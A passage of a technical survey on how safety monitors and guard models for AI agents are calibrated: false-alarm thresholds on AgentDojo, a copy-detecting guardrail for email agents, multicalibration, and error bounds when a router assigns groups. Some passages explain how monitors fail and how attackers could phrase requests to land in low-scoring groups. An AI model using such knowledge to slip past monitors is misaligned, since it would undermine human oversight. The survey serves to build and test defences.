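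On AgentDojo, a threshold failed to carry over to new cases. Gao's calculation put its false positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but 14 of 75 new benign cases (18.67%) raised an alarm. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The 5% threshold gave no false alarms on the same 75 cases. It was set at the second-highest of 100 benign scores, and the threshold that failed was set at the fifth-highest, so a small change in the threshold raised the false positive rate from zero to nearly twice the permitted rate.

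The result depends on how Gao counted false alarms. Each AgentDojo case consists of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt makes the case a false alarm. Gao counted the same way when setting the threshold, so the extra chances for a false alarm don't explain the mismatch by themselves. However, a related monitor that combined activations with the visible text had an FPR of 20% with ten attempts per case and 11% to 12% with one, three or five, after Gao reset its threshold for each number of attempts. The evidence for the failure is therefore strong for a system that retries its tasks many times but much weaker for one that runs each task once.

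False-alarm rates also differed between groups of cases, which the overall rate doesn't show. AgentDojo's tasks come from four suites, one set in the messaging service Slack. At the 5% limit, a monitor that read only the visible text raised false alarms on 2 of 75 benign cases (2.67%). Both were among the 14 Slack cases, a rate of 14.29%. If all benign cases had been equally likely to trigger false alarms, both would have been in Slack about 3% of the time. The true Slack rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

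Every harmful case that the probes and the text monitor caught at this limit was in Slack as well. The other three suites had neither false alarms nor detections, so the operator had in effect bought a monitor for Slack alone. Gao distinguishes a limit on the overall FPR from a limit on the FPR of the worst group,

maxₖ FPRₖ ≤ α,

where k runs over the groups and α is the limit. The thresholds in the study meet only the first kind. The second kind needs enough benign cases in every group, and 100 cases spread over four suites average 25 each, which is fewer than the 29 that Gao's method needs for even a 10% limit.

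### A guardrail that flags copying

Zero false alarms during calibration can also mislead. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has read. A close match raises an alarm, since the agent may be passing on a malicious instruction. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote harmless replies to harmless requests. For each model, Xiao used 192 replies to set a threshold that would allow at most three alarms. Neither threshold raised any, which means that the four highest scores were tied for each model.

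The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 new harmless replies from Luna (7.81%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.94%). It had raised no false alarms in an earlier test, where the calibration and test requests shared their wording. For the new test, Xiao changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the records, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

The 192 calibration replies were not independent, because they came from only 24 request templates. If they had been, zero alarms would have ruled out an FPR above about 1.6% with 95% confidence. If replies to the same template tend to score alike, the sample is closer to 24 independent cases than to 192, and zero alarms is compatible with an FPR of up to about 12%. Luna's 7.81% would fall within that limit, but Sol's 35.94% would still be far above it.

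Whether the guardrail raised an alarm depended largely on the type of reply. At its default threshold, it flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements and 2 of each model's 48 paraphrases. It flagged all 96 of Sol's replies to requests for a quotation or a reused template, and 68 of Luna's 96. Luna's count was lower because Luna often failed to copy the text as asked, not because the guardrail was more accurate on its replies. The guardrail flagged all 30 replies in which Luna copied the text completely.

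Copying tasks made up half of Xiao's test, and Sol's overall FPR was 51%. In an office where 5% of replies were copying tasks and the rest were acknowledgements, the same guardrail at the same threshold would have an FPR of about 5%. An operator there could meet a 5% target and still block every quotation. Raising the threshold enough to let quotations through would also let through malicious instructions that an agent copies word for word, which the guardrail is meant to catch.

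### Recalibrating guard models on one dataset

An earlier study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), encountered the same difficulty with probabilities. It tested ways to reduce guard models' calibration errors, which for Llama Guard ranged from 9.0% on one set of prompts to 68.1% on another. One method was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. The researchers chose the constant on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the rest.

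Llama Guard's calibration error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but its average error on the other six sets of prompts barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.1%. Temperature scaling can make a model's probabilities less extreme, but it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it can't undo a shift of the probabilities in one direction.

Contextual calibration can move that midpoint. It measures the probability a guard model assigns to an input with no content, such as a single space, and uses it to correct every prediction for bias. For the guard model WildGuard, this reduced the error on two sets of harmful prompts from 6.3% and 4.4% to almost zero, but raised the error on a mixed set of moderation data from 33.8% to 58.7%. Because the same correction applies to every dataset, it does harm on those where the model's bias runs in the opposite direction to the one being corrected.

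Newer guard models have lower average calibration error than those of 2024. The best one in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) averages 8.75%, though Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers tested, gave less reliable probabilities. Averages over harmful and benign items can still mislead. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on the benign items it wrongly flagged. The model with the lowest overall calibration error missed more harmful items than any other model tested.

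*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an extreme case. A detector of planted instructions had an overall calibration error of 6.2% on a set of 838 documents, but an error of 90.7% on the 60 attacks among them, because it gave almost all of them a probability near zero. Attacks were only about 7% of the documents, so even an error of 90.7% on them adds only about 6.5 percentage points to the total, and it would add less if attacks were rarer.

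Very confident scores also make a threshold harder to reset. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of cases a score of zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing. When the researchers required a false positive rate of 1%, the model's detection rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

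## Multicalibration applied to language-model confidence scores

The corrections tried on guard models applied one adjustment to every dataset. An operator can instead correct the scores separately for each type of case. This is easy if the types don't overlap, since each case then needs only one correction. But a long prompt can also be a security question, and a correction that suits long prompts overall may be wrong for security questions.

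Multicalibration is a way to correct scores so that they are calibrated for every group in a collection at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness. Later researchers applied it to language models' confidence scores for their own answers.

### The definition

As before, f(X) is the score of case X, and Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Detommaso and colleagues define the bias of the score in group g at score p as

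Δ(p, g) = average of Y − f(X) over the cases in g with f(X) = p.

If 30% of the long prompts that score 0.2 are harmful, the bias for long prompts at that score is 0.1. The group's average squared calibration error (gASCE) is

gASCE(f, g) = Σₚ P(f(X) = p | g) × Δ(p, g)².

Its square root gives a typical error, so a gASCE of 0.01 means that scores in the group are typically off by 10 percentage points. The score is α-approximately multicalibrated if every group in the collection satisfies

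gASCE(f, g) < α / P(g),

where P(g) is the share of all cases that belong to g.

Dividing by P(g) allows larger errors in smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical error must stay below 4.5 points in a group with half the traffic, but it can reach 32 points in a group with 1% of it. In a group with 0.1% of the traffic, the error has no effective limit. An operator who cares about a rare type of case therefore needs a very small α.

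Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, requires only that scores be right on average within each group. Scores that are 10 points too high for half of a group and 10 points too low for the other half would satisfy it.

### Correcting scores in rounds

The basic algorithm rounds all scores to a grid, so that many cases share each score. For every group and every score on the grid, it takes the set S of cases in that group with that score and calculates P(S) × Δ², where P(S) is the fraction of all cases that are in S and Δ is the observed rate in S minus the score. It then shifts the scores in the set with the largest value by Δ, so that they match the observed rate. It rounds again and repeats until every group satisfies the definition.

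Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 cases a score of 20%, and 200 of them are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated for these cases as a whole. The collection has two groups, 400 long prompts and 300 security questions, and 100 cases belong to both. Let α be 0.005.

| Cases | Number | Share harmful | Score at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long security questions | 100 | 70% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
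| Other long prompts | 300 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Other security questions | 200 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 400 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In round 1, 40% of the long prompts are harmful, so their bias is 0.2 and their value is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Among security questions, 30% are harmful, so their bias is 0.1 and their value is 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. The algorithm raises the scores of all long prompts to 40%.

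Security questions now have two scores. The 100 long ones have a score of 40%, but 70% of them are harmful, which gives a value of 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The other 200 have a value of 0.002. In round 2, the algorithm raises the score of the long security questions to 70%.

The algorithm stops after round 2 because both groups are now within the limit. Multiplying the definition by P(g) shows that a group's values, summed over all its scores, must be less than α, and the sums are now 0.003 for long prompts and 0.002 for security questions. Round 2 partly undid round 1, since only 30% of the 300 long prompts that still score 40% are harmful. With a smaller α, a third round would correct their scores.

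The 400 cases in neither group still score 20%, although only 5% of them are harmful. The score is also no longer calibrated overall, since only 6.7% of the 600 cases that still score 20% are harmful. The operator can prevent this by including "all cases" as a group.

The algorithm must eventually stop because every correction lowers the mean squared error. If the cases in a set S share the score v and their observed rate is u, their mean squared error is u(1 − u) + (v − u)². Changing v to u removes the second term, which lowers the error over all cases by P(S) × (v − u)², the value the algorithm used to choose S. In the example, the error falls from 0.160 to 0.144 and then to 0.135.

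Because the error cannot fall below zero, a minimum reduction per round limits the number of rounds. If a group violates the definition, its values total more than α across about 1/α scores on the grid, so at least one value must be about α² or more. Even with the error that rounding adds back, the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. In the example, this limit is 160,000 rounds, though the algorithm needed two.

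This argument applies to the data used to estimate the corrections. Results on new cases can be worse, because a shift estimated from a few cases also fits their noise.

### Confidence scores for answers to questions

Detommaso and colleagues tested the method on four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and six sets of questions. The scores estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. To get the starting score, they asked the model whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They used 80% of the questions for calibration and 20% for testing.

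The prompts were grouped in two ways. In the first, a text encoder turned each prompt into a vector, and a statistical model clustered the prompts using these vectors and the confidence scores. In the second, a language model devised categories, such as "algebra" or "common misconceptions", and assigned the prompts to them.

The main baseline was histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed rate among all cases with that score, regardless of group. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the four models, with groups made by clustering.

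| Questions | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Basic multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than histogram binning on all six because it overfitted. The researchers modified it to correct all of a group's cases above or below a cut-off together, which gives each correction more data. This change produced most of the improvement. They also replaced the constant shift with a fitted line and stopped the algorithm when the error on separate validation data no longer fell.

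The modified version's mean squared error was at most 2.6% lower than histogram binning's, so nearly all of the gain over the uncorrected scores came from ordinary calibration. However, mean squared error also depends on how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can hide differences in calibration.

A second test measured calibration directly. The researchers formed groups from a language model's topic labels, then measured the gASCE on the true topics of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The average error across topics was 0.091 without correction, 0.032 with histogram binning and 0.023 with modified multicalibration. Linear scaling, another method that ignores groups, reached 0.027. Multicalibration had the lowest error in 10 of the 16 topics, but in religion its error of 0.064 was nearly twice that of histogram binning.

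Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied calibration for individual claims in biographies written by language models. They grouped the claims by overlapping demographic attributes, such as whether the biography described a man or a woman. Ordinary calibration worked well over all claims but poorly within some groups, and methods that used the groups improved calibration.

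### What the guarantee covers when a model assigns the groups

The algorithm corrects each case's score using the groups the case was assigned to, even if those assignments are wrong. If a language model labels a question about drug doses as chemistry, the question gets the chemistry correction. The guarantee therefore covers the questions that the model labels as medical, which may differ from the questions that are actually medical. In the earlier example of a router that is right 90% of the time, a score of 11% is calibrated for cases labelled "infrastructure", although 20% of the true infrastructure cases are harmful.

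Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can differ from MMLU's topics because of labelling errors or ambiguous questions. Their topic test shows that correcting scores for the assigned groups can still help the intended ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover the intended groups, and the benefit depends on the labeller's errors. Clusters can't be mislabelled, but only because they have no intended meaning. An operator who needs reliable scores for medical questions can't assume that any cluster matches those questions.

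The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration data. Detommaso and colleagues say that it does not hold for adversarial prompts. This limitation matters more for a misuse monitor than for a confidence score, because an attacker may word a request to fall into a group whose scores the algorithm has lowered.

### Groups based on how the model reasoned

Answers on the same topic with similar confidence scores can still differ in how often they are correct. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give an example from computer security in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. Among answers with 70% to 80% confidence after multicalibration by topic, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. Half were correct when the model's written reasoning included several serious candidates, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers.

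In work published in October 2026, researchers added groups based on reasoning traces. The language model Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the traces and answered ten yes-or-no questions about each trace, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Each of these ten questions defined a group. The researchers also clustered the benchmark questions by topic, forming between 27 and 42 overlapping groups per benchmark.

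The table gives the Brier score, another name for the mean squared error, on held-out questions. Ordinary calibration here means histogram binning.

| Questions | Ordinary calibration | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

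Topic groups alone lowered the error by 7% to 23% compared with ordinary calibration, a much larger reduction than in the 2024 study. Adding reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the error by a further 4.5% to 15.0%.

Some of the benefit of reasoning groups comes from information in the traces that the starting score did not use. An operator could instead give the traces to the model that produces the starting score. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups because the algorithm then keeps scores calibrated within each topic, but they did not test the alternative.

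The labels do not have to be very accurate to help. Adding reasoning groups still lowered the error on all four benchmarks, by roughly 2% to 5%, when a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, assigned the labels. A simple program can assign other groups exactly, based on the length of the trace and how often it contains hedging, contrasting or tentative phrases. These groups lowered the error by 7% to 9% on three benchmarks and about 1% on PopQA.

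However, adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common cases, whose true rates are 100%, 0% and 60% and whose scores are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the first two cases form the only group, the algorithm corrects both exactly. If "all cases" is added as a second group, the largest correction raises the first and third cases together to 80%, so all three cases have the same score. With a loose tolerance of α = 0.2, the algorithm stops there, leaving a higher error than with the first group alone.

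### When ordinary calibration is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, question whether multicalibration is worth the effort. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on data tables, such as loan and medical records, and another 1,700 times on images and text. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the results with those of uncorrected models and of standard methods such as isotonic regression, which ignores groups and fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to observed rates.

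The table gives the calibration error of the worst group in four of the paper's tests. The last column shows results for the better of two multicalibration algorithms.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
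| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, simple neural networks had little to gain from multicalibration, and the difference in the first row is within the variation between runs. Poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, gained a lot, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement. Multicalibration was more useful on images and text, where one of the algorithms improved results for the worst group in five of six tests. But isotonic regression did better on toxic comments, the task closest to a safety monitor's.

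The argument for why the algorithm stops also suggests why a well-trained model may not need it. Correcting a large bias for any group and score reduces the squared error, so a flexible model trained on enough data will already have corrected most of these biases. Isotonic regression can help every group if their scores are all off in the same direction, but not if one group's scores are too high and another's are too low.

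Multicalibration also has drawbacks. It needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on, since a model usually looks well calibrated on its own training data. On 114,000 mortgage applications, setting aside enough cases to improve the worst group lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The algorithms are also sensitive to their settings, many of which brought no improvement. Trying all the settings took one to two hours for a calibration set of 100,000 cases. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether calibration for the worst group is acceptable. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) acknowledges their finding and attributes part of the difficulty to rounding scores repeatedly.

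Rare groups are the main reason not to rely on ordinary training. A bias of 20 percentage points in a group with 0.5% of the cases adds only 0.005 × 0.2² = 0.0002 to the mean squared error, so training does little to remove it. Hansen and colleagues excluded groups smaller than 0.5% of a dataset, so their results don't cover rarer groups. The more accurate of two models can also have more bias within groups. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but more bias for some combinations of sex and ethnicity.

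Multicalibration doesn't make up for the shortage of labelled cases in small groups. The basic algorithm weights each group by its size, so it tends to correct rare groups last. To get reliable scores for a rare group, the operator has to label more cases from it.

Meta's experience is more favourable to multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs on hundreds of the company's models. Engineers specify relevant features, such as a user's age and country, but don't define groups. The method trains decision trees on these features and the current score to find regions where the score is wrong. It corrects the score and repeats the process until the error on validation data rises. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

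In live comparisons on 27 models, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Platt scaling adjusts all scores with a single S-shaped curve, so it is less flexible than the isotonic regression that did well in Hansen and colleagues' tests. On another Meta platform, the method reduced expected calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models.

### Why small groups make the error hard to measure

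Squared biases cannot cancel out, so sampling noise makes the measured gASCE too high. Suppose a group has n cases spread over k score bands, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. In a band with m cases and score p, the observed rate varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Weighting each band by its share m/n and adding them up gives

expected measured gASCE ≈ k × average of p(1 − p) / n.

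In Fedorova and colleagues' MMLU test, an average topic group had about 160 held-out questions. With an average p(1 − p) of 0.12, perfectly calibrated scores that filled all ten score bands would have a gASCE of about 0.0075 from sampling noise alone. The measured averages were 0.011 with ordinary calibration, 0.008 with topic groups and 0.010 with both kinds of groups, so much of the remaining error may be noise. The worst topic's error is even harder to judge, because the largest of 39 noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

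Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that accounts for noise. For each group, they add up the outcomes minus the scores over every possible interval of scores, take the largest total in absolute value, and divide it by the number of cases. This gives the group's error D. For a calibrated group of n cases with scores s, the noise level is

σ = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n,

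and the expected value of D can be as high as 1.6σ. With ten cases that each score 20%, a perfectly calibrated group can be expected to show an error of up to 20 percentage points. With 1,000 such cases, the figure is 2 points. The overall measure is

M = maxₖ Dₖ × σ₀ / σₖ,

where σₖ is the noise level of group k and σ₀ that of all cases together.

The researchers tested it on predictions of whether Californian households had a tablet computer, using up to 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten households. Isotonic regression reduced M from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the adjustment for noise, the worst group's error appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.53, but this unadjusted measure mostly reflected chance variation in tiny groups.

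Adjusting for noise has a drawback for safety monitoring. If a group has 1% of the cases and its scores are similar to those of the whole, its noise level is about ten times that of the whole, so a 30-point error in that group counts only as much as a 3-point error across all cases. M identifies the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration, which may not be the group with the largest error. An operator worried about a rare but dangerous type of case should also check the error for that type and its uncertainty.

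The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. In one of Hansen and colleagues' tests, a decision tree's worst-group error was 0.261 when they sorted scores into ten bands and 0.166 when they used a smoothed measure. A multicalibration algorithm scored about 0.156 on both, which looked like a large improvement by the first measure and a negligible one by the second. The two measures nearly always agreed on image and text datasets with more than 100,000 examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines error differently, adding up absolute biases instead of squared ones, so its figures aren't comparable with a gASCE.

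### The closest test to a safety monitor

No developer appears to have publicly reported multicalibrating a deployed misuse or misbehaviour monitor. Research on guard models still relies on ordinary calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses temperature scaling, and *Safety Reconstructed* measures guard models' calibration error.

In the closest test, Fedorova and colleagues applied their method to BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was unsafe and gave a probability. They then corrected the probabilities using topic groups and the same ten questions about the reasoning. In another version, they added five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm. They evaluated the results on 4,680 examples.

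| Groups used | Brier score | Average gASCE by topic | gASCE of worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Topics and 10 reasoning questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and 15 reasoning questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Topic groups account for most of the improvement. The ten general questions added almost nothing, in contrast to the results on factual questions. The five safety questions lowered the overall error, but the worst topic's gASCE rose from 0.062 to 0.106. This increase may be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.017 and 0.023. If it is real, the version with the best average is the least reliable of the three corrected versions for one type of request.

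The comparison also lacks a version with ordinary calibration, which applies a single correction to all cases, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 0.166 to 0.107 came from using topic groups.

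## When the group label is only an estimate

When a model assigns the groups, multicalibration protects the assigned groups but not necessarily the intended ones. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) calculate how much calibration can differ between the two. They study fairness, where developers often don't know a person's race, sex or other group and have to predict it from other features. An operator who relies on a router's labels has the same problem.

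### What the operator has to know

Let g be 1 if a case belongs to a group and 0 if it doesn't, and let ĝ be the estimate of g from a proxy, such as a router. The proxy's error rate is e = P(ĝ ≠ g), which includes both missed members and outsiders labeled as members. As before, f is the score and Y is the outcome.

A score is multiaccurate to within α if every group satisfies

|E[g(f − Y)]| ≤ α.

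The expression on the left adds up the errors of the group's cases and divides by the total number of cases, so it equals the average error within the group times the group's share of traffic. The multicalibration error applies the same expression to the cases at each score and averages the absolute values, so errors at different scores can't cancel out.

The operator needs three quantities to limit these errors for the true groups. The operator can measure the first, each proxy's error rate e, on a sample of cases with known types. The other two, the score's mean squared error (MSE) and its error on the proxy groups, require a sample of cases with known outcomes. No case needs both labels, so one team could sort prompts by topic while another judges different prompts for harm, as long as both samples come from the same traffic.

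### The bound

The difference between the errors on the true group and on the proxy group is

E[g(f − Y)] − E[ĝ(f − Y)] = E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)].

Only cases that the proxy gets wrong contribute to the right-hand side. Each contributes an error of at most 1, so the total is at most e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another limit: the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (g − ĝ)² is e and the average of (f − Y)² is the MSE, so the difference is at most

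F = min(e, √(MSE × e)).

Bharti and colleagues prove that the multiaccuracy error on a true group is at most F plus the error on its proxy group. The same holds for the multicalibration error, because the argument applies at each score separately. For a collection of groups, the upper bound is the largest of these sums.

Nobody can tighten this bound without further information. Bharti and colleagues construct cases that reach it, in which all the score's errors fall on true members that the proxy misses. An operator who knows separately how often the proxy misses members and how often it includes outsiders, not just the total, could sometimes get a tighter bound.

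If e is 10% and the MSE is 0.01, F is √0.001, or about 0.032. For a group with 10% of the traffic, this allows an average error of 0.032 / 0.1 = 0.32 within the group. The proxy hasn't helped, because one that never put any case in this group would also have an error rate of 10% and give the same limit. An MSE of 0.01 also doesn't show that a monitor is good. If 1% of cases are harmful, a monitor that gives every case a score of 1% has an MSE of 0.0099.

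The table shows the largest average error the bound allows within a group when the MSE is 0.01 and the average error on the proxy group is zero.

| Group's share of traffic | Proxy wrong on 10% of cases | Proxy wrong on 1% | Proxy wrong on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | no limit | no limit | 0.10 |

Rare types of cases are the hardest to protect because the proxy's error rate has to be small compared with their share of all cases. Such a low error rate is also hard to verify. An operator would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that a proxy is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of cases. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the worst group's error divided by its share, so that large errors in small groups stay visible.

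### Experiments on survey data and X-rays

Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on three prediction tasks. Two use a 2018 survey with about 200,000 records from California. One predicts whether working adults earn more than $50,000, with race hidden, and the other predicts whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, with sex hidden. The third task predicts fluid around the lungs from 127,118 chest X-rays. Race and sex are both hidden, and the proxies predict them from the same X-rays.

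The researchers corrected the scores on the proxy groups with the round-by-round algorithm that Detommaso and colleagues used as their basic version. The table gives the guaranteed limit on multicalibration error for decision trees.

| Task | Proxy with the highest error rate | Limit before correction | Limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | White women, 12% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public insurance | Women, 8% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
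| Chest X-rays | White patients, 9% | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The researchers had the true group labels, so they could confirm that the actual errors stayed below these limits. Correction lowers the error on the proxy groups and may lower the MSE, but it can't make the proxies more accurate. On the income task, the proxy for white women could account for as much as 0.12 of the 0.13 that remained after correction.

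The limits were also loose for models that needed no correction. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network had errors of only about 0.03 on the proxy groups, and both were also well calibrated on the true groups. Their guaranteed limits were still 0.11 and 0.12, so about three quarters of each limit came from uncertainty about the groups. Only the decision trees gained from correction, and all the models were already multiaccurate. This agrees with Hansen and colleagues' finding that well-trained models often gain little from correction.

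A limit of 0.13 for the whole collection guarantees nothing about a group with less than 13% of the cases, because a group's error multiplied by its share can never exceed that share. An operator should therefore calculate the bound for each small group separately, though even this may not help. On the income task, the proxy for Black women was wrong on 2.7% of cases. Black women make up only about 3% of Californians, so a proxy that never assigned anyone to the group might have done about as well.

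### Routing errors that depend on harm

The bound is loose partly because it makes no assumption about which cases the proxy gets wrong. The worst case is very unlikely if routing errors are random, but more plausible if attackers can influence the router.

In the earlier example, the router misses 100 of the 1,000 high-scoring infrastructure cases and sends 900 of the 9,000 routine ones to the infrastructure slot, so e is 10%. The operator uses the router's labels to recalibrate the scores, then sends every case with a score above 5% to a reviewer. The table compares random routing errors with errors that favour disguised attacks.

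| | Random errors | Errors that depend on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases among the 100 missed | 20 | 80 |
| Score in the infrastructure slot | 11% | 7.7% |
| Score in the routine slot | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Harmful infrastructure cases reviewed | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Average score of true infrastructure cases (20% are harmful) | 10.1% | 7.2% |

In the right-hand column, the router labels 80 harmful infrastructure cases as routine, and they receive a score of 3.0%. The scores would still pass a calibration check on the router's labels, because they match the observed rate of harm under each label. The bound is also about the same for both columns. It allows an average error of about 60 percentage points among infrastructure cases, while the actual errors are 10 and 13 points.

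Routing errors can also depend on the score without depending on harm. Suppose the router misses 10% of all infrastructure cases but 60% of the high-scoring ones, perhaps because unusual wording both raises the score and makes routing errors more likely. Then only 400 high-scoring infrastructure cases reach their slot, along with the 900 routine ones, and the rate of harm there is 7.5%, not the 11% an operator would expect from the router's overall accuracy. Measuring the router's accuracy among high-scoring cases is enough to explain this gap, even without knowing which cases are harmful. Detecting errors that depend on harm requires cases labeled with both their true group and whether they are harmful.

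*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) gives reason to expect routing errors to follow a pattern. It argues that routers choose the wrong specialist when a case resembles that specialist's field only on the surface. An attack phrased as routine maintenance fits this description. The argument draws on research about human experts, and the paper offers no new data.

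A developer can try to prevent harmful patterns in the proxy's errors when training it. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* shows that models later trained with a proxy can be made fair to the true groups if the proxy is multiaccurate with respect to the class of those models. For a safety monitor, attackers could still find new wording on which the proxy's errors don't average out.

### Hard labels and group probabilities

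Many routers calculate a probability for each type and then keep only the most likely one as a hard label. Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities instead. If pᵢ is the probability that case i belongs to a group, the estimated rate of the outcome in that group is

Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

In the lending example, the true gap in approval rates was 40 percentage points. Hard labels gave a gap of 100 points, while this weighted estimate gives exactly 40. In a second example, the lender approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of group a and 30% of group b in the low-income one. Group a still has the higher approval rate overall, by 10 points, because more of its members live in the high-income neighbourhood. Hard labels give a gap of 46 points, and weighting gives 18.

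Chen and colleagues prove that, with many cases,

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(g, Y | Z)] / P(g = 1),

where Z is the information behind the probabilities, such as the neighbourhood. Weighting is therefore accurate if the true group is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same Z. In the second example it isn't, since the lender favours group b within each neighbourhood.

When race was estimated from the neighbourhood on about 17 million real mortgage applications, hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates and weighting understated them. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a label made the overstatement worse and left more applications unlabelled. A cut-off of 50% left 6.5% of applications unlabelled, and a cut-off of 90% left 63%.

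Weighting also fails in the infrastructure example, even when the probabilities are correct. With random errors, a case in the infrastructure slot has a 50% chance of truly being infrastructure, and a case in the routine slot has a 1.2% chance. Weighting by these probabilities gives a harm rate of 10.1% for infrastructure, about half the true rate of 20%, because true infrastructure cases are more often harmful than routine cases in the same slot.

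*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) examines other advantages of probabilities for calibration. Suppose 1,000 cases each have a 30% chance of belonging to a rare type, but that type is never the most likely type. With hard labels, each case counts only towards its most likely group, so the rare type's group is empty and its measured error is zero. With probabilities, which some conformal methods also use, the 1,000 cases count as 300 cases of the rare type.

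The weighted error also works better when the mix changes. It equals the group's share multiplied by the average error within the group, and a change in the mix affects only the share. The operator still has to recalculate the probabilities, since they depend on how common each type is.

Dai and colleagues also compare two ways to calibrate when the groups themselves are unknown. The first learns the groups and then calibrates each one. Its total calibration error over T cases grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The second applies multicalibration to all plausible groupings at once, and its error grows in proportion to T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. To reduce the average error per case tenfold, the first method needs about 1,000 times as many cases and the second about 100 times as many. The second also works when the groups overlap too much to tell apart.

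These results assume that once all of a case's features are known, also knowing its group does not help predict the outcome. This assumption is more plausible for a monitor that reads the whole conversation than for a router that reads only a short summary.

### What a small sample of true labels adds

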